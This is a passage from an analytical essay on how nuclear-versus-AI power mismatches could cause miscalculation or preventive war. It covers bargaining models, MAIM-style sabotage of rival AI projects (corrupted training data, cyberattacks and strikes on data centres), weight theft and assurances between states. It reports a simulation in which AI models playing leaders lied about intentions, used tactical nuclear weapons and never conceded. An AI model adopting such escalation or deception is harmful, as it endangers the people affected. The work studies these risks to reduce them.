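| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 | No settlement |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Narrow range |
| 1 | −0.30 | 1.55 | Any division is better than war |

A cost of 1 means that each side would lose as much as the whole territory is worth, and in a nuclear war each would surely lose more. Both A and B would rather give up the entire territory than fight such a war, so a disagreement about the importance of AI is very unlikely to lead two nuclear powers to choose all-out war.

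Nuclear-armed rivals might still choose a small war. If both sides expect the fighting to stay limited, such as to drones, cyberattacks and conventional forces in one area, their expected losses may be low enough that no settlement looks better to both than fighting. The political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested in 1965 that a stable nuclear balance could even encourage limited wars, because each side trusts the other not to escalate. This is now called the stability-instability paradox. India and Pakistan, for example, fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

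Coercion is another danger, even when states agree about their relative strength. Fearon corrects Blainey by pointing out that war can also begin because one side misjudges how much the other cares about what is at stake. In Fearon's model, one state seizes something and the other decides whether to fight or accept the loss. A bigger grab is worth more if it succeeds but is more likely to cause a war.

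Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both sides put A's chance of winning a war at 0.55 and that A's losses from fighting would be 0.05, so war is worth 0.50 to A. B is behind in AI but has nuclear arms, and A cannot tell how much B cares about the territory. A thinks B is equally likely to accept losing up to 0.60 of it or up to 0.90. If A takes 0.60, it is certain to keep it. If A takes 0.90, it is equally likely to keep it or to face a war, which gives an average of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70. A therefore does better on average by taking 0.90, despite the 50 per cent chance of war.

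A government can also bargain by raising the risk of a nuclear war that nobody would choose, for example by putting forces on alert or letting ships confront each other. The economist Thomas Schelling made such contests central to the theory of nuclear strategy. Suppose each side would lose 20 times the value of the territory in a nuclear war, and a confrontation has a 1 in 400 chance of causing one. Each side's expected loss is then 20 ÷ 400 = 0.05 of the territory's value, as in the first row of the table. If A thinks it has a 0.70 chance of outlasting B, and B thinks A's chance is 0.55, they may both prefer the confrontation to any settlement. The low risk makes a single confrontation tempting, but the risk would add up over many.

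### Strength that is hard to count or display

The first illustration assumed that both governments knew how strong A was in AI, but in reality they might not. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. They expect different countries to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power, so two sides could enter a war each believing it had a good chance of winning. One of them might not know that its opponent had broken into its networks.

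The choice of measure can matter a lot, as the United States and China show. The United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has 10 per cent, so the American share of their combined total is 72 ÷ 82 = 0.88. Judged by their best models, the American share would be about 0.5. Suppose A used the first figure and B the second, and both gave AI and nuclear arms equal weight. If their nuclear forces were equal, A would put its own chance of winning at 0.69, while B would put A's chance at 0.50. This gap of 0.19 is larger than in the earlier illustration, even though the two sides now agree on how much weight to give AI.

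In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, Sarah Kreps blames uncertainty rather than AI's power for most of the danger. Rivals can see and count nuclear forces, but progress in AI lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders struggle to assess. She compares the present to the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow led to repeated crises. She concludes that fast, visible progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to reason and plan across many fields, could be safer than slow progress in secret. Governments and companies could make their progress more visible by publishing test results and disclosing how much computing power they use.

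Another contributor, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, thinks the speed is itself dangerous because competitors under pressure neglect safety. Kreps's proposal also depends on rivals being willing to reveal what they have, and Kreps admits that a state that did so while its rival stayed secretive could end up at a disadvantage. Faster progress also makes disclosures go out of date sooner, so governments might need to publish almost continuously to keep their estimates close together.

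Telling a rival the truth may not convince it, because a weak state has the same reason to claim strength as a strong one. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon argues that a signal carries information only if a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to send it, usually because sending it requires a sacrifice or a risk.

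States can signal their nuclear strength by testing a missile in view of a rival's satellites or sending a submarine to sea, and their weapons work just as well afterwards. With many uses of AI, a demonstration would destroy the advantage. For example, a government that proved it could break into a rival's air defence network would reveal which flaw the rival needed to fix. Lindsay and Gartzke, who study deterrence across different kinds of warfare, write that deterrence appears to be harder in cyberspace partly because capabilities are secret and it is difficult to prove who carried out an attack.

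Hidden strength contributed to the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had far better intelligence and an effective plan for an offensive, and it knew much more than Russia did about how well the Japanese army could fight. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because it did not expect Japan to dare attack. Japan could hardly have changed Russian minds by revealing its plans, because it would have lost much of its advantage.

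A country with a large lead in military AI could know its own strength but be unable to prove it without weakening itself, and its rival would discount its claims. But some AI strength is visible, because data centres are large and the public can use many of the best models. The main uncertainty is about military uses, especially those that a government has never tried in war.

### Different pictures of the world's polarity

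Leaders may also disagree about how many powers must consent to a settlement. *Rethinking Polarity for the Twenty-first Century* (Zala, 2013) redefines polarity as the number of states with the special status of a great power or superpower. Since status depends on recognition, different governments can count different numbers of poles at the same time. The thesis quotes Wohlforth's remark that "Statesmen can perceive equilibrium and hegemony simultaneously". Zala applies this definition to the years from 1815 to 2012, and discusses perceptions of a world with two poles and of a world with one even between 1815 and 1945, a period in which scholars usually count several great powers.

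Governments with different interests can probably read the same indicators of power differently, since scholars do. Brooks and Wohlforth made a case for unipolarity. In a reply listed by CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Joshua Shifrinson argued that their own preferred indicators suggested the opposite.

A disagreement about how many poles there are affects what states demand as well as whom they expect to defeat. Suppose officials in Washington see two poles and officials in Moscow see three. Washington might settle a question with Beijing and assume that Moscow would accept the result, while Moscow expected to have a veto.

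Beliefs about polarity also affect where a country sends its weapons. Lind describes an American debate between those who want to keep arming Ukraine and Israel and those who want to concentrate on China while allies carry more of the burden. A rival that saw Washington move forces to Asia could mistake a decision about priorities for an unwillingness to defend Europe.

Zala finds that historical legacies are an important source of leaders' perceptions of which states are great powers. If so, these perceptions will change slowly, and leaders may keep treating a state as a great power long after its economy has fallen behind, or fail to recognise a new one. Zala's evidence does not show how often differences in perception lead to war. Governments can also disagree for years about how many poles there are, as long as no dispute forces them to act on their views.

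### Threats that do not carry over

Cross-domain deterrence means trying to prevent an action in one domain by threatening to respond in another. In this research, a domain is usually a place where forces operate, such as land, sea, air, space or cyberspace. Gartzke and Lindsay's *Cross-Domain Deterrence* traces the concept to the last part of George W. Bush's presidency, when American officials worried about attacks on satellites and computer networks. They argue more generally that the means a state chooses affect how well deterrence works.

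Lindsay and Gartzke (2020) note that writers on geopolitics have long assumed that land powers and sea powers have different constraints and opportunities. A navy can blockade a continental state but cannot occupy its capital, and a large army is little use against an island it cannot reach. A nuclear power without frontier AI and an AI leader might have a similar problem. Each could hurt the other badly, but in ways poorly suited to many of their disputes.

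Lewis argues in *Cross-Domain Deterrence and Credible Threats* that threats can fail because opponents may misinterpret them or not feel threatened at all. Suppose state B announces that it may use nuclear weapons if anyone breaks into its early-warning computers. State A thinks it would gain 5 units from an intrusion and lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation. The threat deters A if A puts the chance of retaliation above 0.5 per cent (5 ÷ 1,000). If A puts it at 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is only 1 unit, and A goes ahead. B, which thought its warning was clear, may read the intrusion as preparation for an attack.

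These numbers also show why nuclear threats often work outside the nuclear domain. B only has to convince A that there is a 1 in 200 chance of retaliation. A will ignore the threat only if it is almost certain that B is bluffing, or if it expects to avoid detection. The second possibility is more worrying with AI because a state may think nobody could trace a cyberattack back to it.

A threat to use AI against a nuclear-armed rival has a different weakness: the rival cannot see the ability behind it. A country that leads in AI might warn a rival that it will shut down the rival's electricity grid if the rival puts its missiles on alert. The rival may wrongly think its engineers have fixed the grid's vulnerability, and put the missiles on alert anyway. The leading country then has to follow through or lose credibility, although the rival never meant to test the threat.

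Researchers disagree about how much deterrence theory needs to change because of such cases. In *The Essence of Cross Domain Deterrence*, Sweijs and Zilincik find that one group of scholars focuses on practical requirements, such as technical ones, and leaves the traditional theory intact, while another starts from the nature of today's challenges. The practical view already explains a good deal about miscalculation between a nuclear power and an AI leader, since the mistakes described here come from weak communication and wrong estimates.

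### The case that a mismatch keeps the peace

James Fearon, whose article introduced the bargaining range, is among those who doubt that AI will overturn the nuclear balance. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, so even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, nuclear arms limit how much a state can lose by being weak elsewhere. A nuclear-armed state can then fall behind in AI without fearing for its survival, while a state without nuclear arms has much more reason to panic.

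Changing the stakes in the first illustration can show how strong this argument is. Suppose A and B are disputing only 20 per cent of what they might have fought over, because trying to take the rest would mean nuclear war. If each side would still lose 0.05 of the original total in a limited war, that loss is now 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25 of what is in dispute. A would accept anything above 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 of the remainder, and B would concede up to 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80. They disagree about AI as much as before, but they can easily find a settlement. The weak point is the assumption that each side would lose as much in a war over smaller stakes, since they might fight a smaller war and lose less.

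States that lead in different domains may also have more to trade. For example, A and B might negotiate over limits on missile defence and access to AI chips. B, which relies on its nuclear arms, values getting its way on missile defence at 3 units and on chips at 1 unit. A has the opposite priorities. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 2 units. If B gets its way on missile defence and A on chips, each gets 3. Fearon's article treats links between issues as one of the main ways states can create settlements. Two states with the same strengths and priorities would have fewer opportunities for such trades.

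Separate nuclear, economic and AI hierarchies could also give several governments a stake in peace. A state that leads in even one domain could lose that lead in a war, and it has influence it can use without fighting. This argument is weaker, because a state that leads in one domain may resent its place in the others. Bargains across domains also have to hold when relative strength changes, and Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war by making promises hard to trust.

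Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, raises the main objection to the stabilising view. He argues that leaders act on what they believe about technology, whether or not it is true. A nuclear arsenal that would survive an AI-assisted attack reassures its owner only if the owner expects it to survive. The objection is strongest for states with small arsenals and poor intelligence, and weaker for Russia, whose leaders would need to believe that AI could overcome a very large and varied force.

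On balance, the stabilising view is more convincing about all-out war, which would do so much damage that even a serious disagreement leaves room for a settlement. It is much less reassuring about cyberattacks, confrontations at sea and limited wars, where the expected damage is smaller or easier to ignore and so leaves less room for a settlement.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

If mismatches cause miscalculation, pairs of states that lead in different domains should fight more often than pairs with similar rankings, once researchers control for nuclear arms, distance and past disputes. Each state's leaders should also give more weight to the domain where their own state is stronger. If mismatches instead stabilise relations, such pairs should settle more disputes, and more of their settlements should trade concessions in one domain for concessions in another.

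Counting wars will probably never settle whether mismatches make war more likely. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a crisis ends in war is partly random. If 2 per cent of crises between matched states and 4 per cent of crises between mismatched states led to war, a researcher would need about 1,100 crises of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. The nine nuclear states make only 36 pairs, and few of those pairs have had many crises.

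Records of what leaders privately expected before a crisis would be much better evidence than simulations. If archives showed that both sides expected to win, each relying on the domain where it was ahead, they would directly support the miscalculation view. Governments usually keep such records secret for decades, so simulations are one of the few sources available now.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between two nuclear-armed superpowers. One had superior technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had dominant conventional forces and a risk-tolerant leader. The players were three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played itself once. Over 329 turns, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also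 announced their intentions, and could lie. Nine games were open-ended and 12 had a deadline.

Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule that simulated accidents made its already extreme choices worse. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance.

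One game fits the miscalculation view closely. On turn 19 of a crisis over a regime's survival, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would fear "my 95% nuclear superiority" and so mobilise its conventional forces instead of using nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, which had shown restraint for most of the game and was close to the deadline, chose a large nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Gemini had relied on its lead in one domain to predict the behaviour of an opponent that was about to lose.

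Other results fit the bargaining account less well. Payne finds that conflict escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly credible. If misjudged resolve were the main problem, believable threats should have helped. A likely reason they didn't is that the players refused to concede anything, and clearer information cannot produce a settlement if neither side will consider one.

The experiment cannot show that the mismatch caused the escalation, because Payne ran no evenly matched games for comparison. It is also uncertain how well AI models represent human leaders. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Human leaders would therefore probably use nuclear weapons less often than the models did in Payne's games. *AI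 Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay from AI Frontiers, is sceptical of this field of research and traces the fear behind it partly to films. But whether an AI would ever control nuclear weapons matters less here, because the models stand in for human leaders.

Payne also mentions survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025), which suggest that nuclear threats may be more believable when automated systems back them, because people then have less control over whether to carry them out. A state that was behind in AI could see this as an easy way to use its arsenal as leverage in other disputes, but it would then be less able to stop a war that began by mistake.

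A more decisive experiment would use human players and keep each side's average strength the same while varying how it was spread across domains. One side might have 0.7 of the combined strength in both AI and nuclear arms in half the games, and 0.9 in one domain and 0.5 in the other in the rest. Before the first move, researchers would privately ask each side to estimate its chance of winning. The miscalculation view would have much stronger support if the two estimates added up to more than 1 much more often in the mismatched games and those games also produced more fighting. If players in the mismatched games traded more and fought less, the results would instead give much stronger support to the stabilising view.

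## Preventive action by a nuclear power that is falling behind in AI

Two governments can agree about who is stronger and still go to war if the balance is about to change. A state that expects to grow weaker may fight while its chances are good, because its rival cannot credibly promise to hold back once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to the large, rapid shifts in power that create it.

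Better information does not remove this danger. Powell points out that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

### A two-period model

A simplified version of Powell's argument has two periods. In each, a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both. The rising state would win a war in the first period with probability p and a war in the second with probability p + d. A war reduces the declining state's payoff by c.

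By fighting now, the declining state can expect 2(1 − p) − c. If it waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, since the rising state has nothing more to give. In the second period the rising state only has to match what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 1 − p − d − c, or offer nothing if that figure is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

1 + max(0, 1 − p − d − c)

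Suppose p = 0.3 and d = 0.4, so the rising state's chance of winning goes from 30 to 70 per cent. If war costs 0.05, fighting now is worth 1.35 and waiting is worth at most 1.25, so the declining state attacks. If war costs 1, fighting now is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth up to 1, so it waits. With these chances of winning, it attacks whenever war would cost it less than 0.4.

A deal could leave both states better off than a war. If the rising state gave up 0.7 of the prize in each period, the declining state would get 1.4 in total. The rising state would keep 0.6, as much as it could expect from a war now before subtracting its own losses. But once its chance of winning had risen to 70 per cent, it would have no reason to give up more than 0.25, and the declining state can foresee this.

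If the declining state receives the whole first prize instead of fighting for it, it gains p in the first period but loses d in the second. When war would do little damage, the state therefore fights if d is larger than p. A shift of 0.2 would not lead to war in this example.

Powell's own model has no last period, so much smaller shifts in power can cause war. The declining state's losses continue indefinitely, but the rising state can compensate it only before the shift. If both states care enough about the future, war follows when the shift, multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive a war, is larger than the share that war would destroy.

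| Share of the prize that war destroys | Shift in the chance of winning needed for war |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than about 5 percentage points |
| 20% | More than 25 percentage points |
| 40% | More than about 67 percentage points |
| 50% or more | No shift is large enough |

An all-out nuclear war would surely belong in the last row. Under this model, a leader would start a preventive war against a nuclear power only if they expected the fighting to stop far short of one.

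The two-period model treats the shift as certain and outside either state's control. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) asks why a rising state would not limit its own future power, as states do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs that gives part of the answer. Most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rivals could see those investments perfectly, the threat of attack would deter the state from making them, so preventive war requires some uncertainty about what the state is doing.

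The model also assumes that one war settles the matter for good and that no third state is involved. In the second period, the rising state can take everything from an opponent for whom fighting would be worse than giving in. This is too pessimistic for a nuclear power, because its retaliation would hurt the rising state too. As long as its weapons survived, it could keep much of what is at stake, so waiting would be worth more than it is in the model.

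### Would an AI race invite attack?

A nuclear power that lags in AI is in the position of a declining state. It has the most to fear if it thinks AI will let the country ahead in AI find or disable its nuclear forces.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would invite attack. They start from two assumptions made by supporters of a race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons.

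Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has argued for using AI to achieve military superiority and an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so the phrase would probably alarm Russia's leaders.

Katzke and Futerman accept that a rival might hold back if it did not understand the importance of superintelligence, did not know about the project or thought it could win the race itself. Hope of winning might restrain China, whose models are close to the frontier, but not a nuclear power with no frontier AI. The argument also depends on assumptions that they adopt in order to criticise the case for racing. If nuclear deterrence would still work against a state with superintelligence, the first state to build it would not gain a decisive advantage, and its rivals would lose most of their reason to attack.

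Burdette and Demelash (2025) are less alarmed. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In their framework, the risk depends on the kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes their finding that the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first would raise the odds further.

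A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the finding that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what AGI could do and might expect it to make an attack easier, while a state without it would be acting on a forecast. This suggests that the AI leader is the most likely attacker and a close competitor is the most likely target, so a nuclear power with little AI would be neither.

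Beliefs about AI also seem to affect how aggressively people want to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to react to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is only suggestive, because people who already favour aggressive policies may be quicker to see such an advantage. But if beliefs do have this effect, teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, as Clark observes.

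### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of preventive action could keep the peace. In their view, any state making a bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project, and this expectation will deter all states from trying. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

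Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible actions in order of severity, beginning with spying on developers. Next comes covert sabotage, in which an insider might corrupt the training data or hackers might make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may not realise what has happened. If this failed, a rival could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling systems, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that burying data centres would protect them, since construction could take three to five times as long as usual and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

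*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. It also recommends building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

MAIM resembles the case in which Debs and Monteiro expect peace, where rivals can see an investment clearly and the threat of attack is enough to stop it. But AI progress may not be visible enough for that threat to work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields.

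Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that the leader could exploit this by expanding its training runs so gradually that no single increase seemed worth a crisis. But Delaney also argues that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it, and that a state that began with minor sabotage would show its rival where the limits were. These replies are fairly convincing for cyberattacks but less so for missile strikes, where a misunderstanding would be much more dangerous.

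Governments could also agree in advance on the threshold for preventive action. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, describes when members may take "Protective Actions" against a state that is developing superintelligence. These actions, which other members would have to review, could include limited military force as a last resort. Clear rules would make the threat easier to understand, but governments could still disagree about whether a secret project had broken them.

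Even a state that knew when to attack might not be able to do enough damage. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Destroying all of the 60 or so largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks would still leave about three-quarters of the world's capacity. The leader might keep working in hardened sites or spread a training run across several locations. Delaney replies that computing power is still centralised enough to be fairly easy to sabotage, and that dispersing it would cause the leader delays.

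Whether sabotage is worth the risk of nuclear war depends heavily on its effect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the lagging state would lose 0.4 of the prize if power shifted, and sabotage has an even chance of preventing the shift. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the prize. If the loss from a nuclear war would be 20 times the value of the prize, sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance that it starts one is below 0.2 ÷ 20, or 1 per cent. If successful sabotage would only delay the shift and halve the loss, the limit falls to 0.5 per cent. Quiet cyberattacks might carry a risk that low, but missile strikes on a nuclear power's territory almost certainly would not.

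Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25 per cent. Delaney multiplies a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it will then act, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. These figures are personal judgements, but they show that MAIM can fail even if each step is more likely than not.

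MAIM could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, and Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Cold War deterrence was most stable when neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first. This seems the most serious objection, because better spying would not remove it.

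### What a large nuclear arsenal changes

A nuclear power with little AI does not need to stop its rival's AI progress to survive, as long as it would have enough weapons left after an attack to retaliate. Its motive for preventive action therefore depends less on how good the rival's AI is than on whether that AI could find its submarines and mobile launchers. That capability is probably still some years away.

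A nuclear power with no frontier AI project would have less to lose from an exchange of sabotage. The AI leader would have no such project to retaliate against, so it would have to threaten something else, such as the electricity grid or a military base. This would bring both sides closer to war. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

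But the lagging state would also gain less than China from successful sabotage. China could use a delay in American AI to catch up, while a state with no frontier AI would still be behind when the delay ended. Stopping an American project might put China in the lead. To hold back both leaders, the state would have to sabotage both, which would leave it without an ally among the AI leaders. Its hackers would also face defenders with better AI tools.

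A large arsenal does offer more extreme options. Delaney mentions nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could damage electronics and power grids across the United States and set AI development back by years. A leader would have no good reason to take such a risk while they believed that deterrence still worked, but might consider it if they thought deterrence was about to fail. Exaggerated claims about AI's power to disarm an opponent could therefore be dangerous.

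Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with conventional weapons in March 2026, as part of its conflict with the United States. The attacks are evidence that governments see data centres as military targets, but not that a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

### Choices short of attack

A nuclear power that fears an AI leader is more likely to change its own forces than to attack. It can do this on its own territory, and its rival has much less excuse to retaliate.

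Building more warheads is the most familiar response, but it helps only if the new weapons do not share the old ones' weaknesses, and weapons of a different kind take years to build. Powell shows that the cost can even lead to war, because a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

A faster option is launch on warning, firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This protects missiles whose positions the enemy knows, as long as the warning arrives in time and the order gets through. It also makes accidental war more likely. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that a false alarm led to a launch, the chance of at least one such launch over 20 years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. A state that suspected a state leading in AI of tampering with its warning computers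 would have trouble trusting either an alarm or the absence of one.

Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified. Suppose, in Powell's model, that either side would have a 60 per cent chance of winning if it struck first and a 40 per cent chance if it waited. If both sides care enough about the future, bargaining fails and war follows when fighting would destroy less than about 17 per cent of what they are disputing. A nuclear war would normally destroy far more than that. The danger arises if AI leads one side to believe it could strike first and suffer little retaliation, because the other side then has reason to fire early.

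A government worried about losing its leaders or communications can also delegate the decision to launch to military commanders or an automatic system. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They warn that AI systems can miss things a person would understand, and that an adversary might manipulate them. These drawbacks are worse for a state that lags in AI, since its software would be inferior and a rival with better software would be looking for ways to deceive it. Delegating to commanders avoids this problem, but each extra person with the authority to launch could misread a crisis.

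A lagging state could narrow the gap by stealing the weights of a leading model. It would then not need to stop the leader, which might not notice the theft. But Delaney notes that a country with the same models can still be uncompetitive if it is short of computing power, and the lagging state would have far less of it than China.

The lagging state could instead align with an AI leader, for example by offering energy, diplomatic support or military technology in return for models and chips. This might be the quickest way to get useful AI, and it would not require a confrontation. However, it would create a commitment problem, because the AI leader could not guarantee that it would keep supplying its partner on good terms once the partner depended on it. The partner would also have less to offer as the leader's own nuclear forces grew.

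Launch on warning and delegation are the most worrying of these choices. A government can adopt them quickly and in secret, and they would remain dangerous even if its fears about AI turned out to be wrong.

### Assurances

The AI leader could try to remove the motive for preventive action. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily make such a threat possible, but think adversaries might fear it anyway.

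Such promises are hard to believe because the penalties that make a country keep its word today might not deter it once AI had made it overwhelmingly powerful. A government with good intentions might also change its mind or lose office. Spending money to show goodwill does not solve the problem, because an aggressive government would spend just as much to avoid being attacked before it was strong enough to win.

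Patell and Guest see more promise in a state making investments that it can recover only by keeping its word. The United States could, for instance, keep a large number of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. But a country strong enough to overwhelm its rivals might also be able to take back the chips, or might not be hurt much by losing them. Patell and Guest call this kind of scheme speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like it today.

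Some of their other suggestions would be easier to adopt. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over a first strike and more information about secret weapons programmes that use AI. No single measure would be enough. An adversary also might not distinguish the US government's intentions from those of American companies. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power.

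Even so, an assurance can work without being fully convincing. In the two-period example with a war cost of 0.05, the declining state gets 0.25 in the second period if the rising state exploits its new strength. Suppose it would get 0.65 if the rising state kept to the old balance. If the rising state gives up the whole prize in the first period, a 25 per cent chance of later restraint makes waiting as good as fighting:

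1 + (0.25 × 0.65) + (0.75 × 0.25) = 1.35

If the rising state gives up only 0.8 in the first period, the chance of restraint has to be 75 per cent. A modest increase in trust could therefore prevent a war, but only if the rising state makes large concessions while it is still weak. Patell and Guest add that adversaries may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would last. Each doubt reduces the reassurance an adversary needs.

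Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about a joint agreement not to build superintelligence. They think each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected others to. They also think inspectors could verify such an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This seems doubtful, since developers can use the same kinds of chips to train a frontier model and to answer customers' questions.

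Controls built into chips could help inspectors tell these uses apart. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how rivals could come to trust such controls. Each bloc might supply its own security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. An international body would also supervise the factories and thoroughly test perhaps one device in a thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the body would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. With 100, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore much better at catching large-scale cheating than at preventing the theft of a model, which might require only one altered device.

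A nuclear power outside both blocs would have an extra reason to be suspicious, because the paired processors would protect it only if the blocs did not collude. It might insist on sending its own inspectors, and the AI leaders might refuse. The technology may also take several years to develop, so it could come too late to affect the most important decisions.

Another approach is to make an attack less useful. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that they disperse and protect their systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, whatever the pace of progress. But these measures could also protect a leader that did intend to dominate its rivals, and a frightened rival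 might attack before they were in place.

A state that relies on nuclear weapons for its security may value assurances about those weapons more than assurances about AI models. The AI leader could agree to limit the missile interceptors it puts in orbit, or to stay out of the waters where its rival's submarines patrol. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences to preserve mutual deterrence. A similar agreement would let the leader keep the economic benefits of AI. Its rival could verify much of the leader's compliance with satellites and sonar, but could not check the leader's software for finding launchers.

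## What past mismatches show

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but Western planners believed that the Soviet army could overrun most of Europe. American leaders expected to lose their nuclear lead, which gave them the motive for preventive war that Powell describes, but they did not act on it.

### The American atomic monopoly

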